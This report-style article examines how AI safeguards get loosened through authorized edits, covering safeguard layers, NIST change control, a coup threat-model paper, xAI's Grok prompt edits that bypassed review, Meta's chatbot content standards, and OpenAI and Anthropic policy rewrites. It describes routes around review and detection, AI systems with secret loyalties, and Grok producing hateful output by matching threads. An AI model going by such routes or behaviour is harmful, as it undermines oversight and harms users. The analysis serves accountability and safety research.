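# Weakening AI safeguards through authorized policy and configuration changes

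## How AI safeguards are set and who can change them

AI safeguards are the rules, instructions and filters that limit what an AI model will do for its users. The company that develops a model sets most of them and revises them often, because customers complain about refusals, new risks appear, a competitor offers more, or lawyers want different wording. These revisions can tighten or loosen a safeguard. An authorized weakening is a change that loosens a safeguard, made by someone whose role gives them the right or the access to make it. For example, an employee edits a rule, changes a filter's threshold or ticks a box on a customer's account, and the model then answers requests it refused the day before.

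Most of the documented cases have commercial, political or practical motives, and nobody has shown that any of them was part of a grab for power. They are of interest because they show who could tell that a safeguard had changed and what those people could do about it.

### The layers that govern a deployed model

If a vaccine manufacturer pays for access to a model and wants help with laboratory work on a dangerous virus, several layers of safeguards determine what help it gets.

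The usage policy is the company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. It does not change a model's answers by itself, but it gives the company grounds to warn customers or end their access. The model specification describes how a model should behave and guides its training, which shapes the answers the model tends to give. The system prompt adjusts those tendencies for one product. It consists of standing instructions that the operator (the developer, or a business that builds on the developer's model) gives the model before any user's message.

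A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests or answers for danger and blocks those above a set score, called the threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer of them. The customer tier, a class of customers who receive the same level of access and safeguards, may determine which classifiers run and how strict they are. The company may also grant the manufacturer an exemption, which frees a named customer or account from a rule or filter.

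The safety framework sits above all of these. It is a developer's published set of commitments on testing for severe risks and on what it will do when tests find them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and described the framework as voluntary when it announced version 3.0. A framework does not deal with individual requests, but it may commit the company to having a working filter against biological weapons before a release, for example. Such commitments limit how far anyone should loosen the layers below.

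AI companies publish little about which employees may edit which layer. The table shows the likely arrangement, inferred from how each layer works. Job titles and practices will differ between companies.

| Layer | Who typically edits it | When an edit takes effect | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Senior management, sometimes with the board | At the next test or release decision | A new public version |
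| Usage policy | Policy and legal staff | On a date the company sets, though enforcement may lag | New public text, and old copies if someone saved them |
| Model specification | Research and policy staff | After further training, usually with a new model version | New text if the company publishes it, and internal training records |
| System prompt | Product engineers, or the business that built the product | In new conversations, often within minutes of deployment | An entry in a code repository, if the prompt sits in one |
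| Classifier threshold | Safety or infrastructure engineers | Often within minutes | The settings history, and a shift in the share of blocked requests |
| Customer tier | Sales, account or safety staff | Almost at once | A changed field in the account record, perhaps a contract |
| Exemption | A senior manager, or whoever keeps the list of exempt accounts | Almost at once | A list entry, an internal ticket or a contract clause |

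The safeguard layers that outsiders can read are generally the ones that change slowly, while changes to the faster layers are recorded in internal systems that only staff can see. An outsider who notices that a previously blocked request now goes through will also struggle to tell whether the threshold moved, the prompt changed, or a new version of the model was released.

The layers overlap, so loosening one does not necessarily remove the protection of the others. Raising the threshold for blocking a request, for example, has little effect if the model is still trained to refuse it. But a company can also exempt a single customer from its usage policy without changing the public text.

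The company's own staff also use its models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model used inside the company may have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. They consider it plausible that companies run such models with incomplete guardrails, but say there is no public evidence either way. Their proposals include granting internal access in tiers according to need, and having a board and a technical team oversee internal use. Outsiders would find it even harder to notice weakened safeguards on an internal model, because they cannot send it test requests.

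### Breaking a safeguard and changing one

A user who tricks a model into giving a forbidden answer breaks a safeguard without authorization, and so does a hacker who steals an engineer's password and switches off a filter.

An employee with valid access may also change a safeguard without the approval that company rules require, as xAI said had happened with prompt edits to its chatbot Grok. Or the employee may follow every rule and loosen the safeguard with the company's full consent. Both count as authorized weakening because "authorized" here means that the employee's job gave them access to the safeguard, whether or not anyone approved the particular change.

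The distinction matters because each case needs a different defence. Passwords and intrusion alarms keep outsiders away from the settings. Approval rules stop an employee from acting alone, provided the software enforces them. Neither defence works against a change that the company has properly approved. The only protection then is for someone to examine the change itself and judge it to be bad.

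### Change control, step by step

Change control is a procedure by which people request, review, approve, deploy and record changes. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it in detail. NIST published the current revision in September 2020 and issued a minor update in August 2025. The catalogue serves mainly US federal agencies and was written for ordinary information systems, but a system prompt or a classifier threshold fits its description of a configuration setting well enough, since each is a changeable parameter that affects the system's security or functionality.

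The central control, CM-3, begins with the organization determining which types of change the procedure covers, before anyone requests a change. If a company includes code but treats prompts as product copy and exemptions as a matter for the sales team, prompt changes and exemptions, two of the fast ways to loosen a safeguard, never reach a reviewer.

To make a listed change, someone writes a request explaining why it is needed. In the vaccine example, an account manager might explain that the biology classifier blocks legitimate work and ask for a six-month exemption for one account. NIST describes automated tools that document such a proposal, notify the people who must approve it, and flag it if they have not decided within a set time.

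The next step is an impact review under control CM-4, in which staff with security or privacy responsibilities analyse the change before it goes live. They may try it in a separate test environment, where they look for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility and "intentional malice". After deployment they check that the affected safeguards still work. For an AI company this could mean running a fixed set of dangerous requests through the altered system. Reviewing the exemption would also mean asking what happens if the manufacturer's login leaks.

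A group usually approves changes. NIST calls it a Configuration Control Board or a Change Advisory Board. An enhancement to CM-3 adds security and privacy representatives to the group because configuration changes can have unintended side effects. NIST's *September 2011 ITL Bulletin* (2011) lists sample forms from a companion guide, including a change request, a board charter and an impact analysis template. Some decisions need approval at a higher level than these boards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes one case in Anthropic's safety framework. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on an estimate of marginal risk, which is the risk the company adds to what exists anyway, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. The trust is a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

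CM-5 covers deployment and allows only qualified and authorized people to make changes. The strictest version is dual authorization, or two-person control, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to selected parts of the system. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder.

The record should then show what the organization decided and what it did. Organizations keep earlier configurations so they can restore them, and they log the use of privileged functions, which include disabling or altering a security control. Under control CM-6, they also identify, document and approve any deviation from their established settings, which is similar to granting an exemption. The weakness is that NIST lets each organization choose how long to keep the record, so a company could delete the history of a change after a month and still follow the letter of CM-3.

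Emergencies need a quicker route. The closest provision in NIST's catalogue is an override of access controls that people in named roles may use under conditions defined in advance, such as a threat to human life or to a critical mission. Each use leaves an audit record. An AI company might want a similar override for when a faulty classifier starts blocking every customer. However, NIST's text sets no expiry for an override, and a filter that an engineer loosens during an emergency may well stay loose unless someone is responsible for checking it.

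Even federal agencies do not apply all of these controls to every system. NIST sorts its controls into baselines, which are starting sets for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high harm. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a third-party reference page, lists the automated block on unapproved changes only for high-impact systems. No baseline includes periodic review to find unauthorized changes, according to the same page, so an agency has to choose to add it.

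Separation of duties applies throughout the procedure, so the person who proposes a change may not also approve or deploy it. NIST presents this rule as a way to address the abuse of authorized privileges. It also says that people who administer access should not administer the audit functions, since they could then hide their own misuse. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so the rule protects less against people who work together. Requiring two signatures, for example, constrains a chief executive much less than an engineer if both signatories report to the chief executive.

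The automatic alarms and periodic reviews in CM-3 target unauthorized changes, so they do not flag a weakening that the board has approved. The impact analysis, a board member's objections or the written record of the decision can still reveal it, but only if the analysis was honest and somebody outside the approving group reads the record.

### Safeguards that a leader could remove

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme version of this problem. They argue that AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. They think the most likely culprits are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They warn that an AI workforce might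 obey only the leader of an institution, that AI systems might have secret loyalties, or that a few people might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves.

The authors recommend rules against such uses in model specifications and government contracts, technical measures to enforce the rules, and sharing information and decision-making more widely. Much of this is up to the people it is meant to restrain, and the authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the mitigations on the way to seizing power. They also note that laws are generally hard to establish and remove, while internal company policies are easier to establish and remove. Every layer in the table above is an internal policy unless a law or contract requires it.

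They still expect the mitigations to reduce the risk substantially, partly because some of them cannot be removed by one party alone. A government, for example, cannot by itself rewrite the terms of service of the AI systems it buys. But this protects against the government more than against the company, because the company wrote the terms. To protect against the company, the customer needs a say in changes, and Forethought recommends contracts that give both sides real bargaining power, including vetoes over especially dangerous deployments. NIST's catalogue includes a similar measure called joint authorization, in which several officials must approve putting a system into operation and at least one of them comes from another organization.

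Other mitigations would be hard to remove because powerful people benefit from them. A leader who ends outside scrutiny or takes back shared decision rights harms others who may resist, and a coalition might be strong enough to preserve even a measure that one person could in principle cancel. This seems right for removals that people notice, such as expelling auditors, who will object. But an executive who adds one account to an exemption list takes nothing visible away from anyone, and people can't organize against a change they haven't heard of.

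Security rules that greatly reduce researchers' productivity are also easier for a power-seeker to remove, whereas a leader has no good excuse for dropping a measure that barely slows researchers down. The same applies to commercial filters. If a classifier blocks many harmless requests, people can sincerely argue for loosening it, and someone with worse intentions could make the same argument. A plausible business reason for weakening a safeguard is therefore weak evidence of either good or bad motives.

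The paper also suggests that many would-be abusers are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to have the means. Safeguards that keep people from happening to gain those means might then prevent most coup attempts, even if a determined person could dismantle them. This is plausible but very hard to test, because people who never had the opportunity leave no record of what they would have done with it. Finally, even powerful leaders have an interest in protections now, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. That interest presumably fades once it becomes clear who is ahead, which is a reason to settle the protections early.

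How much a technical measure helps depends on which part of the system it monitors. Forethought proposes taking a digital fingerprint of each model right after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. It would reveal tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, but not an edited system prompt or a raised threshold, because these changes leave the weights intact. Detecting them would require a similar record of the prompts and settings, such as an append-only log, where people can add entries but can't remove any without detection.

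### What "detectable" means

Most of these reasons for hope depend on somebody noticing the change. Whether a change is detectable involves four questions: who can detect it, how soon, in how much detail, and with what power to respond?

An edit to a system prompt may be visible to every engineer with access to the repository but not to customers, regulators or the company's board. Where full publication is impossible, Forethought proposes at least informing a significant number of employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. This would make a change much more detectable than if only two colleagues on the same team could see it.

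What people can do about a change to a safeguard depends on when they learn of it. If they are notified before deployment, they can object, and if they are alerted an hour afterwards, they can have the change reversed quickly. Someone who discovers it a year later by comparing archived web pages can establish what happened, but too late to prevent it.

Companies disclose policy changes in varying detail, from a bare statement that they have updated their policies to the exact words and numbers before and after. A changelog is a company's own list of what it changed between versions. A redline is a marked-up copy that shows every textual difference. A silent change is a material change that the company's account of a revision fails to identify, so a reader who relies on the changelog will miss it. Thresholds and exemptions have no public text to compare, so a useful disclosure of changes to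 them includes the old and new values, the accounts affected and the reason given.

Responses to a change that weakens a safeguard include questioning it, vetoing it, reversing it, imposing a fine and taking one's business elsewhere. Colleagues of whoever made the change are usually best placed to see it early and in full, but they may have the least power to stop it. An engineer who spots a worrying log entry but has nobody safe to tell can do little about it, which is why Forethought wants secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a failsafe. Regulators can have a great deal of power, but they depend on the information that reaches them, which may arrive late and without much detail.

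## Internal review of changes at xAI and Meta

Internal review is usually the earliest chance to stop a bad change, and in 2025 xAI and Meta missed that chance in different ways. At xAI, one employee edited the chatbot Grok's instructions without asking anyone, and a later edit bypassed the company's review. At Meta, reviewers approved chatbot rules that included passages the company later called an error.

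xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Grok also runs on Musk's social network X, where users can tag the bot in a post and get a public reply. A bad edit to that bot's system prompt shows up in front of a large audience within hours, so Grok is about the easiest case for detection that one could ask for. The same edit to a model that drafts private documents for businesses would have far fewer witnesses.

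The known edits slanted Grok's answers or changed its tone, and nobody has shown that any of them disabled a filter against dangerous requests. But an employee could use the same routes to delete a safety instruction from a system prompt.

### The edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users on X found a new instruction in the chatbot's public system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", believing it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved. He also said that xAI reverted the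 change as soon as people pointed it out, and that he thought the system was working as it should.

Babuschkin was right that outside scrutiny worked, since users found the line and xAI acted on their complaints. The company's internal review looks much weaker. One person could put an instruction about xAI's own owner into a live product, and by Babuschkin's account it was users who reported the problem. He blamed a new hire's unfamiliarity with the company's culture, but a company that enforces an approval step doesn't have to rely on every new hire knowing its culture. The only evidence that the employee meant well is Babuschkin's word, and there is no evidence that anyone ordered the edit.

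Removing the line may not have fully restored the old behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The article suggests that further training or adjusted output probabilities may have caused this. A change in the sources that Grok found online might also explain it. When someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point", conceding the lack of openness but not describing those controls.

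In the next incident, somebody modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts on unrelated subjects, including a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern that day. Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the episode lasted several hours.

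xAI posted an explanation late on 15 May, and VentureBeat reproduced it in full. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies and core values. It also said that someone had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) went online about 42 hours after the edit, so the public had an official account within two days. The account left out the name of the person, the way around the review and the text of the edit.

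The missing text matters more than the missing name. When users asked, Grok produced what looked like its own instructions, including one to treat the genocide claim as real, but a language model can invent such text. On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives, and xAI did not clarify whether the two were connected. Anyone with the exact text could probably have settled the matter in an afternoon by running the same questions with and without it.

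xAI called the edit unauthorized, but whoever made it had enough access to change a live prompt, and Newsday (2025), in a report from the Associated Press, attributes the change to an employee. xAI's promise of new measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review" suggests that its software had not enforced the review rule, three months after the February edit had exposed the same weakness.

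### July 2025: a deliberate edit and an accidental one

In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved the chatbot significantly. At 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, xAI added new lines to the prompt it published on GitHub, a site where developers share files and track edits. According to The Verge's article *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, without repeating this to the user, and it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated.

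Nobody at xAI disowned this edit. It was company policy, made publicly and presumably with whatever approval the company required. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported about 40 hours later that users were complaining of more conservative answers, and that Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI had traced the shift to the new prompt and dated the edit to Monday. Publishing the prompt let outsiders see what xAI had told its chatbot to do, but gave them no means of getting the instruction changed.

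On Tuesday 8 July the bot posted praise for Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, as Jewish Insider reported, gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. Some of the press blamed the permission to be politically incorrect that the bot had been given on Sunday, but xAI attributed the posts to a different cause.

According to the company's statement of 11 July, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to an "upstream code path" went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. This was code that affected the instructions reaching the bot, and the update brought back a set of retired ones by accident. xAI said it saw the bad responses on Tuesday morning and ran ablations, which means taking out parts of the instructions to find which ones cause a behaviour. It singled out three lines:

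- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

According to xAI's analysis, the last two caused much of the harm by making the bot match whatever was already in a thread. If users had posted hate speech, Grok produced more of it, because it prioritized a fitting and engaging reply over refusing. The faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

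None of the three lines comes from Sunday's edit, though the one about offending people resembles it, and none was in the public record. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending the politically correct appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The GitHub history up to 8 July included the deliberate edit but not the one that xAI holds responsible.

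xAI's explanation is plausible. The worst posts came after Monday night's update, about 31 hours or more after Sunday's edit. xAI also kept or soon restored the permission in question. The revised prompts in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* still allow politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supports them, and The Decoder's later coverage records no second wave of posts like those of 8 July. The permission alone was therefore probably not enough to cause them.

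The permission may still have contributed to the posts. xAI did not publish the results of its ablations, and its statement doesn't mention a test of the retired lines without Sunday's addition. xAI removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, as The Decoder noted, while Grok 4's prompt contained a version of it. The removal could have been a precaution, or xAI may have suspected that line too.

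The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* offers better evidence of how Sunday's edit affected ordinary political answers. It describes an experiment in which reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its developer interface, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say with the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, further edits had shifted the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, while answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version of Grok that lacked these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

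The reporters chose the prompts themselves, so Monday's faulty code is unlikely to explain the differences. The experiment can't show what caused the antisemitic posts, because survey questions are very different from hostile threads on X. But it shows that the approved, published edit changed Grok's politics, which outsiders could measure only because they had the old prompts.

In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple" and that the company carries out extensive evaluations before updates. Jewish Insider's account of her letter does not make clear whether those evaluations covered the faulty update and missed its effect, or whether nobody ran them because the update looked like routine code. Senators asked xAI in a letter what testing it completes before it deploys changes to Grok (Office of Senator Hickenlooper,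 2025). A company that reviews edits to the prompt file but not the code that assembles the final prompt would have to admit that some changes to the prompt go unreviewed. For this reason, the first step in NIST's change control procedure is to decide which kinds of change it covers.

### How xAI's promises have held up

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from bypassing review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

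xAI's promise to publish its prompts is the easiest to check, and at first publication put the company ahead of most of the industry. The Verge, in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, counted xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies it had checked that made their prompts public. In July, xAI also used the repository to document fixes. Willison (2025) relayed xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had been searching the web for xAI's or Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and that the company had adjusted the prompts and shared the details on GitHub.

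On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, by then under the name SpaceXAI, showed that the repository of Grok's prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025. The company was still using the page, since other repositories there had updates from August and September 2026. xAI may have left the prompts unchanged for those ten months, but it altered them at least three times between 6 and 15 July 2025, so it seems much more likely that it changed them without publishing the changes. Willison (2026) now describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

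Even an up-to-date repository would not prove that the bot uses the published prompt. GitHub displays the files that xAI uploads, but the bot runs on whatever prompt xAI's servers load, and in July 2025 the two differed. Willison called manual publishing inadequate and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. This would keep xAI from forgetting to publish a change, but xAI would still control the publishing software. There is no public evidence that the published prompts match those in use in 2026, and a ten-month-old file gives little reason to assume that they do.

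The promise of mandatory review is much harder to assess, because xAI did not say who reviews prompt edits, whether software enforces the approval, or whether the rule applies to senior managers. Democratic members of the House raised the last point in a letter to the Secretary of Defense about the Pentagon's plan to use Grok, asking whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the Pentagon's version, according to Jewish Insider. If it worked, a review rule that binds engineers but not Musk would have stopped the February edit, but it would not stop an edit that Musk wanted.

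If xAI had set up its monitoring team by July, that month's faulty update was an early test of it. The update went live at 11 PM, the company noticed bad responses the next morning, and the bot stayed online until about 3 PM. Overnight monitoring should have shortened that period, although nobody outside xAI knows how soon after 11 PM the bad posts began. On 8 July, the Grok account credited "the millions of users on X" with helping the company find problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). In all three incidents, users or reporters noticed odd behaviour in public before the company explained it.

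### The chatbot rules that Meta's reviewers approved

An internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out which answers were acceptable from the company's assistant, Meta AI, and from the chatbots on its platforms. Jeff Horwitz, who obtained the document for Reuters, told Tech Policy Press that it was used by both Meta employees and the contract workers who help train the models. The rules could therefore shape a chatbot's behaviour through training without users seeing them.

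In August 2025, Global News carried the Reuters report on Meta's chatbot standards, which allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* adds that chatbots could describe a child's body as "a work of art". The document ran to 200 pages and included a section on users who describe themselves as children. "Acceptable" answers were not necessarily ideal or preferable, so the standards set an outer limit rather than a target, but that limit was the safeguard and it was very loose.

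According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the rules. On paper this looks like a good review, since it involved several departments and an ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. The removal Meta described to Reuters did not include the passages on race or medicine. In a letter, Senator Markey's office noted that Meta had called it an error to include the passage on children, and objected that the company did not revise the standards until Reuters exposed them.

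Busy reviewers may have skimmed the 200 pages and approved a passage they hadn't properly read, or they may have read it and thought it acceptable. The separate section on children and the worked examples make it less likely that reviewers simply missed a stray sentence. Markey's letter also points out that Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms, so the examples should have struck a careful reader as odd. But nobody has published the reviewers' comments, so both explanations remain possible. Either way, the formal approval gave Meta's management false assurance that the rules were acceptable.

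### Reviewers who answer to the person proposing the change

Court documents from New Mexico give some idea of the pressures on reviewers at Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. He obtained internal messages through pretrial discovery, and they became public in January 2026. Reuters reported that safety staff had warned that Meta's chatbot companions could have sexual interactions, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg approved access for minors. The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff, who work to prevent harm.

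According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, a February 2024 summary records Zuckerberg's view that companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, under a framework of "choice and non-censorship". He still wanted to block sexually explicit interactions for younger teenagers. Nick Clegg, then a senior policy executive, warned that sexualized conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and provoke a backlash. In another exchange, quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the generative AI group's leaders had pushed back.

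Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so his views appear only in other people's summaries. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone rejected the allegations and said the attorney general had relied on selected documents. The messages concern access to chatbot companions and don't establish that Zuckerberg knew of or influenced the romantic passages in the content standards. They do suggest that people at Meta raised the right objections but could not overturn a decision from the top.

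Meta's failure differs from xAI's in February and May. A lone xAI employee got around a sound rule, and better software could have stopped the edit to Grok's prompt. Stricter enforcement at Meta would only have ensured that the same departments approved the same standards. A reviewer who shares the proposer's aims may not see a problem, and if they do see it, their career may depend on the person who wants the change. xAI's deliberate edit to Grok's prompt on 6 July was probably the same kind of failure as Meta's. Musk had announced the direction in advance, so an xAI engineer reviewing the new lines would have been judging whether they carried out the owner's wishes at least as much as whether those wishes were wise.

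Adding reviewers from more departments helps less than one might expect. Lawyers tend to consider liability, policy staff political trouble, and engineers whether the rule will work. Each can approve a document in good faith, assuming that someone else has checked whether it is decent. A reviewer who is assigned to argue against the change and reports to a manager outside the product group would be more useful than a fourth or fifth approver.

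### The case for review anyway

The February edit is the kind of change that even modest review can catch. Babuschkin described an employee who thought it would help. Almost any colleague would have asked whether a chatbot that the company advertised as "maximally truth-seeking" should have an instruction shielding Musk and Trump by name, and that question might have been enough to stop the edit. People who loosen safeguards for ordinary reasons, such as user complaints or a deadline, often don't much want to defend the change once someone questions it.

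Review also identifies people who can be held accountable. Reuters could report which departments at Meta had approved the content standards, so Meta could not easily blame a single careless author. xAI attributed its February edit to an unnamed former OpenAI employee and named no one after the May edit. If xAI had shown that two people approved each change, the public could at least have asked about the second person.

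The record of a review is valuable even when the company makes the wrong decision. An employee who objects in writing creates a dated document, and so does a manager who overrules the objection. The New Mexico filings contain such exchanges, which let outsiders tell, to some degree, whether a company never thought of a danger or heard about it and went ahead. Changes that bypass review can also leave some trace, and xAI could give an approximate time for its unreviewed May edit. But that kind of trace won't include the reasons for the change or the arguments against it.

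Every additional reviewer is also someone who could later tell a board member, a regulator or a reporter about the change. Horwitz has not said who gave him Meta's standards, and the source may not have been one of the people who approved them. But a document that goes through several departments and then out to contract workers is much harder to keep secret than an instruction that one engineer adds at 3:15 in the morning. A company that wants to hide a change therefore has a reason to keep the group of reviewers small.

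For these reasons, review is more useful for establishing what happened than for preventing it, at least when senior people want the change. Witnesses will not talk without protection, and someone must have the power to demand the records. Meta's internal messages from early 2024 became public about two years later, and only because a state had sued.

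## Edits to published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

The public learned of Meta's chatbot standards from a reporter and of its internal messages from a lawsuit. Changes to published rules are much easier to track, because anyone can save a copy and compare it with the next version. Public objections to the OpenAI edits described below still took between two days and almost a year and a half to appear. When Anthropic announced an edit in advance, most press coverage focused on something else.

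### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, rewrote its usage policy. Two days later The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported that OpenAI had removed the policy's ban on military use.

| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Bans "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Users must not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
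| Weapons | Lists "weapons development" as a banned activity | Gives "develop or use weapons" as an example of harm |
| Armed forces | Lists "military and warfare" as a banned activity | No such ban |

The new policy is stricter in one respect, since it covers using weapons as well as developing them, but a lot of military work involves neither. For example, the old policy barred an army from using ChatGPT to process procurement orders of any kind, while under the new one the army could argue that processing orders harms nobody. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as the application wasn't directly involved in developing weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought that the old policy had clearly ruled out military work and that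 the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of warfare is legal, so a policy that stresses compliance with the law could permit it.

OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the policy "clearer" and "more readable". Its spokesperson Niko Felix said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, now that ordinary users could build their own chatbots with its tools. He wrote that "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp.

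That is a reasonable argument for shortening a long policy, but it explains the removal of this ban much less well. "Military and warfare" was already about as clear as a rule can be, and Felix declined to say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. He gave a fuller reason in a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January. He said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

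The two explanations are compatible, since a company can want both to shorten its policy and to work with the Pentagon. But the deletion was a silent change, because a reader who had only the first explanation would have taken it for a matter of style.

The quick discovery was probably partly luck. The Intercept had already asked OpenAI in 2023 whether it would enforce the military ban, and OpenAI would not say, so the site had a reason to check that line. OpenAI might have been able to remove a less famous rule from the same policy without anyone noticing.

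Press coverage led OpenAI to explain the change, but the company did not restore the ban. Its October 2025 policy prohibits developing, procuring or using weapons, and allows national security or intelligence work only with the company's review and approval. OpenAI has thus replaced a general ban with case-by-case decisions that outsiders can't follow by reading the policy.

### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2026

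Anthropic gave its users far more warning. It announced a rewritten usage policy on 8 October 2026 in a post that listed the main changes. The policy took effect 35 days later, on 12 November.

Many of the changes tighten the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which the company keeps online, already banned designing or producing weapons. The current *Usage Policy* extends the ban to software and components for targeting and fire control, and to mounting weapons on drones. It also bans tracking people without their consent, even if the user only analyses data that somebody collected earlier, and using Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate, charge or arrest.

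The new policy dropped an important restriction on election work, the September 2025 ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". According to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), the old ban could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides or sending ballot cure notices, which tell people how to fix a mistake on a postal ballot so that it counts.

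The ballot example is a good one because nobody can send such a notice without knowing whose ballot has the mistake. Translating a voter guide doesn't obviously require personal data, although choosing which voters should get it in Spanish might. Both examples would justify an exception for neutral voting information, but Anthropic removed the whole ban. Under the election rules, a campaign may now ask Claude to write a different message for each voter, based on their age, worries and past donations, provided the messages are truthful and don't hide who sent them.

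Other rules still limit this. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) notes that deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data remain forbidden. The surveillance section may also apply, because it covers targeting a person by monitoring their online activities without consent. The text is unclear about whether this includes a campaign that buys a file of voters' browsing habits. Anthropic's staff will have to decide, and their decision may never appear in the policy.

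The removal looks larger when compared with older versions of the policy. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned promoting any candidate, party or political position, which ruled out targeted campaigning. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would narrow this ban because users had complained that it interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. Voter and campaign targeting stayed prohibited until the 2026 rewrite removed that prohibition. Each step came with a sensible reason and looks modest next to the previous version, but together they took Anthropic from refusing all campaign work to allowing personalized campaign messages in a little over two years.

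### Where the attention went

The same update forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. The company meant the rule for extreme cases and exempted ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Claude could already end persistently abusive conversations, and Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* (2026) reports that ending them will remain the main means of enforcement. The rule therefore changes little in practice, but it raises the question of whether a chatbot can suffer.

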